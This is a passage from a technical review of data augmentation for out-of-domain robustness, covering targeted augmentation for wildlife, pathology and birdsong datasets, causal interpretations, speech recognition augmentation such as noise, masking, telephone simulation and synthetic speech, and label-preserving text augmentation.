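$$\text{targeted}\ \le\ K\left(\frac1D+\frac{2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\ln(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{D(1+\gamma^2r)^2}\right)$$

The bound for no augmentation applies when $D<p_{\text{dom}}$, and generic augmentation has the same bound. In the targeted bound, $r$ is any number between 0 and 1 that satisfies $D>2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\ln(4Dp_{\text{robust}})/(1-r)^2$. A larger $r$ gives a tighter bound but requires more domains.

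Suppose the variance ratio is 10, there are 5 useful and 500 spurious dimensions, and the training data covers 200 domains. In units of $K$, the excess risk without augmentation is at least $1-200/505\approx0.60$. With domain-invariant augmentation it is exactly 1, because the model learns nothing from the habitat. For targeted augmentation, $r=0.2$ is allowed because it requires just over 181 domains. The bound is then

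$$\frac{1}{200}+\frac{2\times7\times\ln 4000}{200\times(1+10\times0.2)^2}\approx0.005+0.065=0.07$$

The 200 domains provide only 200 combinations of attributes, which leaves at least 305 of the 505 dimensions undetermined. More images from the same domains would make the estimates of those 200 combinations more precise but add no new combinations. Targeted augmentation removes the 500 spurious dimensions from the problem, and 200 domains are plenty for learning the remaining five.

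Gao and colleagues also simulated this case with limited data. With 100,000 examples, generic augmentation did no better than ordinary training. With 5,000, it helped by making individual examples harder to memorise, but targeted augmentation did much better when there were fewer than 1,000 domains. Domain-invariant augmentation also beat ordinary training on the smaller dataset when there were few domains.

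The targeted bound can't explain results on datasets with very few domains, because it requires at least 29 domains even with a single useful dimension. Two of the three real datasets that Gao and colleagues tested have three and nine training domains. For those datasets, the theory can guide the choice of augmentation but doesn't guarantee a gain.

### Wildlife, tumours and birdsong

Gao and colleagues designed one augmentation for each dataset. For iWildCam, which has 243 training cameras, they used a segmentation mask to cut out the animal and pasted it onto a photograph with no animals in it. The new background had to come from a camera that had also recorded that species, so the trees changed but the habitat stayed roughly the same. More than a third of the training photographs contain no animals, so there were many backgrounds to choose from.

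On Camelyon17, the three training hospitals stain tissue differently, which changes its colour. They also treat patients at different stages of cancer, which changes the shapes of the cells and is useful for finding tumours. Gao and colleagues use stain colour jitter, an existing method, to vary only the colour. If $x$ is a pixel's colour and the matrix $M$ describes how each stain absorbs light, the method computes the amount of each stain, $S$, and converts a slightly altered amount back into a colour:

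$$S=-\ln(x)\,M^{-1}\qquad\qquad x'=\exp\big(-(\alpha S+\beta)M\big)$$

The random number $\alpha$ is close to 1 and $\beta$ is close to 0. With $\alpha=1.1$ and $\beta=-0.02$, for example, a stain amount of 0.80 becomes 0.86. The tissue looks as if another laboratory had stained it, but the cells keep their shapes. This may be why the method works well on a dataset where Wiles and colleagues found that general changes of colour strength did harm.

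For the third dataset, BirdCalls, Gao and colleagues collected 4,897 five-second clips from 12 microphones, nine of which supply the training data. The task is to identify which of 31 species is calling, if any. They turn each clip into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, then cut out the bird's call and paste it onto a birdless recording from the same region. This keeps regional sounds, such as Amazonian insects. They then vary the colours of the spectrogram to imitate different microphone settings.

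The table gives scores in new domains. SpecAugment blanks out parts of a spectrogram. LISA mixes images of the same class from different domains, and DeepCORAL trains a model to compute similar features in every domain.

| Training method | iWildCam (macro F1) | Camelyon17 (accuracy, %) | BirdCalls (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| RandAugment | 33.3 | 75.3 | – |
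| Mixup | 28.9 | 69.4 | 26.3 |
| CutMix | 28.4 | 60.9 | – |
| SpecAugment | – | – | 22.8 |
| Random frequency filters | – | – | 31.8 |
| LISA | 29.6 | 73.6 | 29.4 |
| DeepCORAL | 30.3 | 62.3 | 27.7 |
| Targeted | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

On Camelyon17, stain jitter outperforms RandAugment, the best alternative, by 15.2 points. The standard errors are 0.9 points for stain jitter and 1.7 for RandAugment, so the gain is too large to come from a lucky training run.

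Better classification in general doesn't explain the gains either. On BirdCalls, removing background noise scored 75.4 on familiar microphones, almost the same as the targeted augmentation's 75.6, but only 31.6 on new ones. On iWildCam, the targeted augmentation had positive effective robustness, meaning it did better out of distribution than its in-distribution score would predict, while generic augmentations did about as well as predicted. BirdCalls still has room for improvement, since a model trained on just 365 clips from the test microphones scored 51.9 on other clips from them.

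Several generic methods lowered performance. SpecAugment lowered the BirdCalls score by five points in new domains but raised it slightly on familiar microphones. CutMix lowered scores on both image datasets. Gao and colleagues suggest that such methods also distort the object or the useful domain features, for example by mixing cells of different shapes. Mixup doesn't fit that example well, since it raised accuracy on Camelyon17 and lowered scores only on the other two datasets.

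### How much does keeping the habitat matter?

To test this, Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera and bird calls onto recordings from any region. The score in new domains fell from 36.5 to 34.7 on iWildCam and from 37.8 to 33.7 on BirdCalls, though these unselective versions still beat every generic method. Preserving the habitat therefore helps, but most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from changing the background at all.

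This result is milder than the one in the linear model's worked case, where domain-invariant augmentation did worse than ordinary training. The difference may be partly because Gao and colleagues augment only some of the images. On iWildCam they searched for the best share between 50% and 90%, so the model was also trained on unaltered photographs in which habitat was correlated with species. Their simulation on the small dataset shows that randomising everything can also help when there are few domains.

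The rule for choosing backgrounds takes little expertise to apply. Gao and colleagues compared it with pasting animals only onto backgrounds from the same country, and the scores were nearly identical (36.5 and 36.7). A list of which cameras have recorded which species can therefore be used instead of a map of habitats. The rule helps little with a species that only one camera has recorded, because every new background comes from that camera.

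Targeted augmentation also helped a much stronger model. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model, stain jitter raised accuracy at the new Camelyon17 hospital from 96.0% to 97.1%, and copy-paste raised the iWildCam score from 43.5 to 45.5. The gains were smaller than on the original networks, but stain jitter still removed over a quarter of the CLIP model's errors at the new hospital.

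### Can the design be automated?

The main objection to targeted augmentation is the preparation it requires. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, point out that copy-paste needs segmentation masks and stain jitter needs knowledge of staining, and that neither carries over to a dataset with a different kind of shift. Their alternative blends each labelled image with one from another domain. It mixes the two images' amplitudes, which keeps the outlines, and their pixels, which restores detail.

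That method chooses the strength of the frequency mixing at random. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, instead choose it according to how sensitive the model is to each frequency:

1. Take a labelled image and an unlabelled image from the target domain, such as the new hospital.
2. Measure how much the loss would change if the amplitude $A_1$ of each frequency in the labelled image changed slightly. Call this sensitivity $G$.
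3. Convert $G$ into a mixing weight $w$, using its mean $\mu_G$ and standard deviation $\sigma_G$ over all the frequencies considered:

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G-\mu_G)/\sigma_G}}\qquad\qquad A_{\text{mix}}=(1-w)A_1+wA_2$$

4. Rebuild the image from the mixed amplitudes and the original phases, then blend it with a pixel mixture of the two images.

Wang and colleagues aim to disturb the frequencies on which the model depends most, so frequencies with higher sensitivity take more of their amplitude from the target image. The share is 50% at average sensitivity, 73% at one standard deviation above the average, and 27% at one below. They also set upper and lower limits on the share.

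The table shows scores in the target domain with parts of the method removed. The task in Galaxy10 is to classify the shapes of galaxies photographed by two telescopes.

| Augmentation | iWildCam (macro F1) | Camelyon17 (%) | BirdCalls (macro F1) | Galaxy10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| Pixel mixing only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 68.2 |
| Frequency mixing only | 35.6 | 95.7 | 37.6 | 77.9 |
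| Fixed low-frequency pattern instead of sensitivity | 36.0 | 96.1 | 38.4 | 80.5 |
| D-GAP | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 | 83.4 |

Frequency mixing accounts for most of the improvement. Guiding it by sensitivity adds less than a point on iWildCam and Camelyon17 and two to three points on the other datasets. It also makes each training step take almost four times as long as a step of ordinary training.

D-GAP scores higher than the hand-designed augmentations, but the comparison with Gao and colleagues is uneven. On Camelyon17, D-GAP's starting model had 91.4% accuracy before any of this augmentation, while their model had 90.5% after stain jitter. D-GAP also uses unlabelled images from the place where the model will be used. A hospital may have such images before it installs a tumour detector, but D-GAP then adapts the model to a known condition rather than preparing it for an unknown one.

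A model may also be sensitive to a frequency because it reveals the tumour, which is useful, rather than the hospital, which is spurious. Wang and colleagues checked whether the most sensitive frequencies depend more on the domain than on the class. On Galaxy10, the top 10% of frequencies overlapped by 0.56 for images from the same domain but different classes, and by 0.54 for images of the same class from different domains. This small difference is weak evidence that D-GAP finds the spurious features. The method may work mainly because mixing amplitudes suits these datasets.

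Roder and Schweighofer (2026) automate copy-paste instead in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. A person marks which patches contain the object in a few hundred images, and a small network learns to mark them in the rest of the training set. Another network fills the holes left in the backgrounds. Their method then pastes each object onto varied backgrounds during classifier training.

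Roder and Schweighofer's hardest test on Waterbirds removes every training image of a water bird over land or a land bird over water. Methods that give more weight to unusual combinations then have no such images to weight, and GroupDRO's accuracy on the worst group is 27.6%. Background swapping reaches 92.2% with 287 marked images. The next best method reaches 79.1% and requires an exact outline of the bird in every training image. In the same test, adding Mixup, CutMix and colour changes to ordinary training reduced worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. They suspect that heavy generic augmentation makes models rely more on backgrounds.

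The marked area should cover the whole object, even if it takes in some background. Including some background with the bird hardly affected accuracy, but marking only patches entirely within the bird reduced it sharply, probably because parts of the bird then stayed in the background. The filling method matters less, since replacing the filling network with the image's average colour lowered accuracy by about two points.

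Roder and Schweighofer tested the method only on datasets deliberately built with spurious backgrounds. Swapping backgrounds freely is the right choice there, but on iWildCam it loses information about the habitat. A camera-trap project could combine their automatic cutting with Gao and colleagues' rule for choosing backgrounds. This would automate most of the work, but someone would still have to know that the shift is in the background.

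### When colour carries the label

Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, trained networks to detect prostate tumours in infrared images with ten bands, which act like colours. The bands measure how strongly proteins, fats and other molecules absorb infrared light. They also photographed the same tissue after ordinary staining. Although the infrared images contain more chemical information, a ResNet-50 trained on them had 76.4% accuracy on new patients, compared with 83.9% for one trained on the stained images.

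The infrared model relied almost entirely on colour. When Oh and colleagues replaced each image with its average colour and retrained the model, its accuracy fell by less than half a point. The same change lowered the stained-image model's accuracy by more than 20 points.

This looks like a good case for colour augmentation, and a mild version did help. Adding slight random noise to each band in half of the training images raised accuracy to 79.7%, although with only 14 patients the uncertainty is about five points either way. Stronger noise made the results worse because, as Oh and colleagues suggest, it may suppress real signs of disease along with the spurious part of the colour.

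In Gao and colleagues' terms, the spectrum mixes useful and spurious features, and adding noise to every band doesn't separate them. Using a network to translate the infrared image into an artificial stained one, then training a classifier on both, worked better and raised accuracy to 84.7%. The classifier could then use shapes and textures without losing the chemical information.

### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

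Changing a feature at random resembles an experimental intervention, which sets a variable independently of its usual causes and so breaks any link those causes created between it and the outcome. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) shows that augmentation can imitate an intervention without a new experiment. If a transformation doesn't affect the true outcome, the augmented data has exactly the same distribution as if the transformation had been part of the process that produced the images.

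Suppose a hospital treats sicker patients and also happens to use a darker stain. Let $X_1$ be a real sign of disease, $C$ the hidden difference between hospitals, $X_2=C+N$ the darkness of the stain, and $Y=X_1+C$ the severity of the disease. If $X_1$, $C$ and the noise $N$ are independent with variance 1, ordinary regression gives the stain a weight of

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(X_2,Y)}{\text{Var}(X_2)}=\frac{1}{2}$$

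The correct causal weight is 0, because darkening a slide doesn't cause disease. Augmenting the stain with random noise of variance 2 raises the denominator from 2 to 4 and halves the weight to $1/4$. At new hospitals where staining is unrelated to the patients, the excess squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Adding the same noise to an unrelated feature would leave the weight on the stain at $1/2$.

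Akbar and colleagues prove the general version for a linear model with unlimited data. An augmentation that leaves the outcome unchanged never increases the error caused by hidden common causes, and reduces it only if it disturbs the features linked to those causes. They conclude that such augmentation is safe to use generously, but that choosing one that removes the bias may require domain knowledge.

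Akbar and colleagues also tested the idea on a physical device. Its light sensor measured small images on a laptop screen while hidden lamps disturbed both the sensor and the camera recording the images. Adding noise to the images brought the estimated effect closer to the true one. They kept the number of training examples the same in their experiments, so the improvement didn't come from having more data.

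The causal view and Gao and colleagues' theory differ on whether to randomise habitat. Moving an elephant into a forest doesn't change its species, so by the causal standard it is safe to randomise the whole background. The resulting model would be better prepared for an elephant in Guatemala. But Gao and colleagues want the best average accuracy at new cameras, where elephants still live in savanna, and randomising the habitat lowered performance there by 1.8 points. The better choice depends on whether the link between habitat and species will hold where the model is used. It is likely to hold for wild animals at a new camera, but not for animals in a zoo.

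## Which augmentations make speech recognition hold up in new conditions?

A speech recognition model may make many more mistakes in an echoing room or on a bad phone line than on recordings like its training data. Adding background noise and echoes to the training audio has helped on real noisy speech, although echoes alone have given mixed results. Simulating phone lines in training helps a lot on simulated calls, but there is little evidence from real ones. Masking parts of the audio also improves recognition, mainly by reducing overfitting.

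Speech recognition is usually scored by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the lights off" and the model writes "turn lights of now", it has deleted "the", replaced "off" with "of" and inserted "now". That is three errors in four spoken words, so the word error rate is 75%. The rate can exceed 100% if the model inserts many words.

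### From the speaker to the recording

A simple model of recorded sound is

$$y=\mathcal C\big(s*h+g\,n\big)$$

Here $s$ is the speech, $h$ is the room's impulse response, $n$ is background noise, and $g$ sets its loudness. The channel $\mathcal C$ includes the microphone, the phone line and the codec that compresses the sound. The impulse response is the sound a microphone picks up from one very short click in the room, including all the echoes. Convolution, written $*$, adds a delayed and weakened copy of the speech for each echo. If the only echo arrives one time step later at half strength, speech samples of 2, 4 and 0 become 2, 5 and 2.

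Each part of the model has its own augmentations:

| Part | What varies in real use | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Speech $s$ | Voice, speaking rate, pronunciation, vocabulary | Speed and pitch changes, synthetic speech |
| Room $h$ | Room size, walls, distance to the microphone | Convolution with measured or simulated impulse responses |
| Noise $n$ | Traffic, machines, other people talking | Adding noise clips at random levels |
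| Channel $\mathcal C$ | Microphone, phone network, codec | Removing frequencies, compressing, clipping, cutting out short pieces |

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the strength of the speech with that of the noise, in decibels (dB). RMS is the root mean square, a signal's typical size:

$$\text{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\text{RMS}(s)}{\text{RMS}(g\,n)}\qquad\qquad g=\frac{\text{RMS}(s)}{\text{RMS}(n)}\,10^{-\text{SNR}/20}$$

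Suppose the speech has an RMS of 0.10 and the noise clip has an RMS of 0.05. Mixing them at an SNR of 10 dB requires scaling the noise by $g=2\times10^{-0.5}\approx0.63$, which gives it an RMS of about 0.032 and a tenth of the speech's power. At 0 dB, $g=2$ and the two have equal power.

### Speed changes and masking

Speed perturbation plays a recording slightly faster or slower, usually by 10%. At 1.1 times the original speed, a ten-second recording lasts 9.1 seconds and a voice at 200 Hz rises to 220 Hz. This imitates a different speaker and takes little extra work, because the transcript stays the same.

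*SpecAugment* (2019) introduced a method that alters spectrograms during training. It blanks out a random block of neighbouring frequencies and a random stretch of time, and sometimes warps the time axis slightly. In one set-up, the masks covered up to 27 of 80 frequency bands and up to one second of speech. On the harder test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the word error rate was 10.0% with all three operations, 11.0% without frequency masks, 10.9% without time masks and 10.1% without warping.

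A time mask looks a little like a brief loss of sound on a phone line, and a frequency mask looks a little like a missing band. But a phone line removes the same high and low frequencies throughout every call, which a random mask rarely does. *SpecAugment* instead attributes the benefit to turning an overfitting problem into an underfitting one. *Multi-head Monotonic Chunkwise Attention For Online Speech Recognition* (2020) likewise describes masking as a form of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. Masking may also teach a model to infer a hidden word from the words around it.

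Results on new domains fit this explanation. In Gao and colleagues' bird-call tests, SpecAugment helped only on microphones represented in the training data. Speech recognition models trained with SpecAugment can still do very badly on datasets they weren't trained on.

### A test across datasets

In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (2021), Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues trained the same type of network on five English datasets, separately and together, using SpecAugment throughout. The datasets were Wall Street Journal articles read aloud (82 hours), TED talks (452), sentences read by volunteers for Common Voice (693), LibriSpeech (960) and telephone conversations (2,300).

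They then continued training the combined model on noisier recordings. They added a noise clip with probability 0.4, at an SNR between 0 and 40 dB, and reverberation with probability 0.2. Two of the tests used speech from outside all five datasets: home conversations recorded by distant microphones (CHiME-6) and social media videos with difficult audio. The table gives word error rates measured without a separate language model and leaves out the newspaper model, which transferred worst.

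| Training data | LibriSpeech, easier test (%) | Common Voice (%) | Telephone (%) | CHiME-6 (%) | Hardest videos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 12.4 | 36.7 | 23.6 | 70.5 | 44.1 |
| Common Voice | 36.3 | 15.4 | 46.9 | 77.9 | 73.5 |
| LibriSpeech | 2.7 | 29.9 | 27.6 | 79.6 | 50.3 |
| Telephone | 14.4 | 50.7 | 6.9 | 67.0 | 44.7 |
| All five | 2.5 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 56.9 | 32.9 |
| All five, with noise and reverberation | 2.6 | 13.3 | 6.3 | 51.7 | 32.7 |

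The LibriSpeech model's error rate was eleven times as high on Common Voice as on LibriSpeech, although both datasets consist of people reading aloud. Combining the datasets helped more than augmentation did, so large and varied training data is a serious alternative.

Adding noise and reverberation still reduced the error on CHiME-6 by 5.2 points, almost to the 51.3% of the official baseline, which was trained on that dataset. The gain on videos was at most 0.9 points, and error rose slightly on the five datasets used in training. Likhomanenko and colleagues conclude that this augmentation improves generalisation across domains. Their results support that conclusion for new recordings with a lot of noise, but not for the training datasets.

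A small amount of real data can replace the augmentation. After fine-tuning on ten minutes of transcribed video, the augmented model had 30.4% error on the hardest videos, compared with 31.3% for the other model. After 100 hours, both had 26.8%.

### Which noises matter?

Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026), in *NOPE-HYPE*, built a noise simulator with separate controls to find out which properties of background noise are worth imitating. It works in several steps:

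1. Measure how a real recording's energy is spread over frequencies, and generate random noise with the same spread.
2. Make the noise slowly louder and quieter.
3. Add short sounds such as clicks and knocks.
4. Add chatter, made from short pieces of other people's speech.
5. Optionally add the room's echoes, then mix the noise with clean speech at a chosen SNR.

Two speech models were fine-tuned on 50 hours of English speech to produce written Hindi translations. Word error rates are high in this task because a correct translation can use different words from the reference.

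| Noise in training | SeamlessM4T error (%) | Whisper error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 57.2 |
| Gaussian | 44.7 | 62.7 |
| Pink (stronger at low frequencies) | 43.1 | 57.0 |
| Real recordings from 12 environments | 42.9 | 55.6 |
| Simulated | 42.2 | 55.5 |

Gaussian noise was worse than no noise, while the simulator did as well as real recordings. On noisy speech, a version of the simulator that matched only the frequencies had 46.5% error, compared with 44.6% for the full simulator. Adding chatter reduced error from 46.4% to 45.0%, and whether the chatter was continuous or came in bursts made little difference.

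Patel and colleagues also looked for a few environments that could represent all 12. If $d$ is one minus the correlation between two environments' frequency profiles, they chose the set $P$ of $k$ environments that solves

$$\min_{|P|=k}\ \max_{i}\ \min_{p\in P}\ d(e_i,p)$$

This keeps even the worst-covered environment $e_i$ close to some member of the set. The largest distance was 0.077 with one environment in the set (a bus) and 0.032 with three (a café, a laundry area and a car). Adding more environments brought smaller improvements.

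The choice among those three hardly affected the results. With the best simulator settings for each, error on speech with real noise was 43.8% for the café, 43.2% for the laundry area and 43.8% for the car. So background speech and changes over time seem to matter more than which place the noise imitates. But Patel and colleagues didn't compare training on all three environments with training on all 12, so it isn't clear how much using only three reduces accuracy.

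Adding room echoes increased error by about two points on both noisy and clean speech. Patel and colleagues suggest that the simulated echoes didn't match the test recordings. *DASH* (2026) found that masking and noise worked well together on LibriSpeech, but adding reverberation made results slightly worse. LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks, whose readers sit close to the microphone, so a model gains little from learning to handle distant speech. On CHiME-6, where the speakers are far from the microphones, a mixture that included reverberation helped, but Likhomanenko and colleagues didn't test reverberation separately from noise.

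### Telephone lines

Ordinary telephone calls keep only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz, which removes some of the sound that distinguishes consonants such as "s" and "f". In *TeleASR-Amharic*, Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026) studied customer service calls in Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia. They couldn't release real calls because these contain names and account details, so eight people recorded scripted conversations in a studio. The researchers then degraded the recordings to resemble what they had heard on the real network.

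The harshest version imitates an old mobile connection. It keeps only 400–2,500 Hz, evens out the volume, distorts loud sounds, adds noise and a 50 Hz electrical hum, and silences the call one to three times for 50–200 milliseconds. A model built for Amharic had 40.6% error on the studio recordings and 79.4% on this version. Accuracy on clean speech did not reliably predict accuracy on phone speech. OmniASR-LLM-7B, a much larger multilingual model, had 31.6% error on the studio recordings but 84.3% on a simulated modern phone line, where the Amharic model had 49.3%.

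Marilign and colleagues fine-tuned the Amharic model on 1,115 hours of speech and applied telephone effects to either 10% or 40% of the recordings. The 10% version did best. Its error fell from 79.4% to 60.7% in the harshest condition but rose from 23.2% to 25.8% on clear read speech. Adding data alone helped more than adding augmentation alone.

The test used the same kinds of simulated effects as the training, so it shows that the model learned to handle the simulation, but not how much its errors would decrease on real Ethiopian calls.

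Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, did include real calls, for the related task of finding when each word starts and ends. Half the training clips went through one of six simulated telephone conditions. The table gives the average timing error:

| Test recordings | No telephone augmentation (ms) | Telephone augmentation (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Read sentences, six conditions used in training | 17.1 | 11.2 |
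| Read sentences, two codecs not used in training | 17.6 | 12.2 |
| Real landline conversations | 24.5 | 23.2 |

The gain carried over almost completely to new codecs, but much less to real calls. Most of the damage came from the narrow frequency range rather than the compression, and every simulated condition had the same narrow range, so the new codecs were not very different from the old ones. The gain on real calls may also have been smaller because the training data already contained about two hours of them.

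Codecs can also make labels wrong in this task. Zolkepli found that one common MP3 setting delays the audio by 138 milliseconds, so every word-boundary label would be off by that much unless the program corrects for the delay.

### One policy for many speech tasks

Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli (2026), in *Wav2Aug*, looked for a policy that researchers could use on any speech task without tuning. They started with nine operations on the sound wave and tried hundreds of settings on three speech recognition datasets. If setting $c$ reduces the error on dataset $d$ by $\Delta_{d,c}$, its score is

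$$Z_c=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\frac{\Delta_{d,c}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

where $D$ is the set of datasets, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gains from all the settings tried for that operation. This prevents one difficult dataset from deciding everything. Suppose setting A reduces error by 2 points on one dataset and 0.3 on another, while setting B reduces it by 4 and 0.1. B has the higher average gain, but the two settings get the same score because each is better on one dataset.

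Adding noise at 0–10 dB worked best when each augmentation was tested alone, followed by removing narrow frequency bands, silencing short stretches, changing speed, clipping loud sounds and swapping small pieces of the recording. These six form the default pool, from which the program applies two at random. Adding babble from other speakers, changing the volume and flipping the sign of the wave ranked lower. The pool contains no reverberation or telephone codecs.

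The settings then stayed the same for ten new datasets. The table compares them with whichever standard SpecAugment setting did better on each task. For emotions and spoken commands, it compares them with a version that masks a network's internal features.

| Task | No augmentation (% error) | SpecAugment (% error) | Wav2Aug (% error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, Arabic | 20.38 | 19.11 | 19.60 |
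| Recognition, German | 11.41 | 7.31 | 7.47 |
| Recognition, English talks | 10.24 | 8.20 | 8.35 |
| Recognition, Mandarin (characters) | 6.89 | 5.80 | 6.08 |
| Recognition, English speech sounds | 16.37 | 15.23 | 15.43 |
| Keyword spotting | 4.11 | 3.62 | 2.81 |
| Identifying the language | 20.55 | 16.80 | 15.58 |
| Detecting when someone speaks | 9.19 | 8.44 | 6.20 |
| Recognising emotions | 25.52 | 25.40 | 23.50 |
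| Understanding spoken commands | 14.41 | 13.96 | 13.93 |

SpecAugment was slightly better on all five recognition tasks, even though the researchers had tuned Wav2Aug for recognition. Wav2Aug was clearly better on keywords and speech detection. The differences on emotions and commands were no larger than the variation between training runs.

Masking may suit transcription because a long sentence gives the model enough context to guess what is missing. A keyword recording has little context, and one of the two SpecAugment settings raised keyword error from 4.11% to 5.06%. *Noisy student-teacher training for robust keyword spotting* (2021) points out that a mask can remove the keyword itself, which makes the label wrong.

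Training on two differently augmented copies of each recording in the same batch helped further. On three of the tasks, the average error reduction rose from 16.5% to 19.6% with Wav2Aug and from 10.6% to 15.4% with SpecAugment. The second copy takes more memory and time, and using four copies brought little or no improvement over two.

These tests show that one policy works for many tasks, but they don't show that it prepares models for new conditions, because each model was tested on data from the dataset it had trained on.

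### Synthetic speech

Noise and masking can't teach a model words missing from its training data. In *Synthetic Data Domain Adaptation for ASR*, Yamashita, Nagatsuka and colleagues (2026) used language models to write sentences containing specialist terms, such as air traffic control call signs. They selected a varied subset, converted it into 50 hours of synthetic speech, and fine-tuned Whisper on it.

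Text-to-speech programs pronounce everything too regularly, so they also had a language model respell many of the sentences to imitate accents and slips of the tongue. "Boeing", for example, became "Bo-in". The program read out the respelled text, while the training transcript kept the correct spelling. The table gives word error rates on real recordings from two air traffic datasets and the Indian Supreme Court:

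| Training speech | ATCOSIM (%) | ATCO2 (%) | Court (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 57.1 | 20.3 |
| Synthetic, earlier method | 28.8 | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Synthetic, with specialist terms | 23.9 | 47.1 | 17.8 |
| The same, with SpecAugment | 24.3 | 44.3 | 21.1 |
| The same, with respelling | 21.2 | 41.1 | 16.8 |

Respelling helped on all three datasets, while SpecAugment helped on only one. Supplying a list of specialist terms helped most with recognizing those terms. In the court recordings, error on them fell from 85.6% to 36.8%. But Yamashita and colleagues took the list from the test data, and the earlier method did not use this list. A real user could often supply a list of product or staff names, but it would miss some of the words that come up.

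Adding more synthetic speech helped only up to a point. On ATCO2, error fell from 51.4% with 10 hours of synthetic speech to 47.1% with 50, stayed at 47.1% with 100, and rose to 48.5% with 200.

Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?*, measured how much real speech can be replaced with synthetic speech, using customers' calls to banks. Training on 54 hours of real calls gave 8.7% error. Replacing half of the calls with synthetic versions raised the error to 10.1%. Keeping all the real calls and adding synthetic versions made almost no difference, but the error fell to 8.0% when the synthetic speech also included echoes measured in rooms.

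The synthetic speech scored 4.36 on an automatic measure of naturalness before the echoes were added and 1.34 after, while real calls scored 2.08. As with stylised images, the less natural examples trained a better model. Labrak and colleagues think the echoes make up for synthetic speech's lack of irregularities. They ran each experiment once, and results fluctuate by about 0.4 points between mixtures, so small differences may be due to chance.

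A model's accuracy on synthetic voices is also a poor predictor of its accuracy on real speakers. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a model trained on cloned children's voices had 2.1% error on cloned test speech but 16.4% on real children's speech. Tests with synthetic speech can overstate errors too. *Synthetic Twins* (2026) cites earlier work in which 21% to 34% of the failures found with synthetic speech didn't occur with human speech.

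The voices used to train a speech generator limit what it can add to a dataset. In *Data Augmentation for Pathological Speech Enhancement*, Hou, Hermann and Kodrasi (2026) trained models to remove noise from the speech of people with Parkinson's disease. Adding a few recordings made with voice-cloning programs helped only minimally, and adding enough to double the dataset made the results worse. The cloning programs had learned from typical speakers and didn't reproduce the patients' speech well. Mixing the patients' real recordings with noise at more levels helped most.

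### When speed is part of the label

Changing the speed of a recording leaves its transcript correct, but other labels may depend on speed. *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (Sun, Zhu and Shi, 2025) uses recordings of English learners graded from A2 (low) to C1 (high). Beginners pause longer and more often than advanced learners. Playing a beginner's recording 10% faster raises 100 words a minute to 110 and shortens every pause, so the speaker sounds more fluent than their grade indicates.

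Sun and colleagues wanted one of their models to predict the grade as well as the words, so they avoided speed changes and used SpecAugment's masks, which leave the overall rhythm intact. They masked only the A2 recordings, which contain just 2.7% of the words. Ordinary fine-tuning had reduced the overall word error rate from 10.2% to 9.2% but increased it by about a fifth for A2 speakers. Masking reduced the overall rate to 7.4% and helped the A2 speakers too. Sun and colleagues didn't test speed changes, so it's unknown how much harm those would have done.

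Some medical recordings raise the same problem. *SpeechDx* (2026), a set of clinical speech tests, normally varies the speed of recordings by up to 10%. For recordings used to detect COVID-19, it varies the speed by only 5%, because larger changes could distort the breathing patterns.

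## Does augmenting text improve accuracy on new domains?

Augmenting text has usually improved accuracy on new domains by about two points at most, and some methods have reduced it. A small change to a sentence can change its label, so few text operations are as safe as mirroring or cropping a photograph. Counterfactual augmentation changes the label on purpose, but for natural language inference it has done no better than the same amount of ordinary data.

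### One word can reverse the label

In natural language inference, a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In an example from *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021), the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is an entailment. Changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" makes it a contradiction. Changing "lady" to "woman" doesn't affect the label.

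A slight blur changes thousands of pixel values but almost never changes what a photograph shows. Random word edits treat "lady" and "two" the same way, even though one may matter more than the other for a given task. For example, a model that sorts sentences by topic could ignore the number of children mentioned.

### Four ways to rewrite a sentence

The main label-preserving methods are random word edits, back-translation, corrupting and reconstructing a sentence, and paraphrasing with a language model. The table shows how each might change a mildly positive restaurant review, "The food was not bad but the service was slow".

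| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Random word edits | The meal was not bad but service the was slow |
| Back-translation | The food was decent but the service was slow |
| Corrupt and reconstruct | The pizza was not bad but the service was terrible |
| Paraphrase by a language model | We ate fairly well, though the waiters took their time |

Easy Data Augmentation (EDA) edits text at random by replacing words with synonyms and by inserting, swapping or deleting words. *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets the rate of each operation to 10%. At that rate, deletion removes one of the review's ten words on average. It has a 10% chance of removing "not", which changes the review from mildly positive to negative.

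Back-translation translates a text into another language and back. *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025) uses different intermediate languages to get several versions of one text. The wording changes, but the meaning is preserved to the extent that the translations are accurate.

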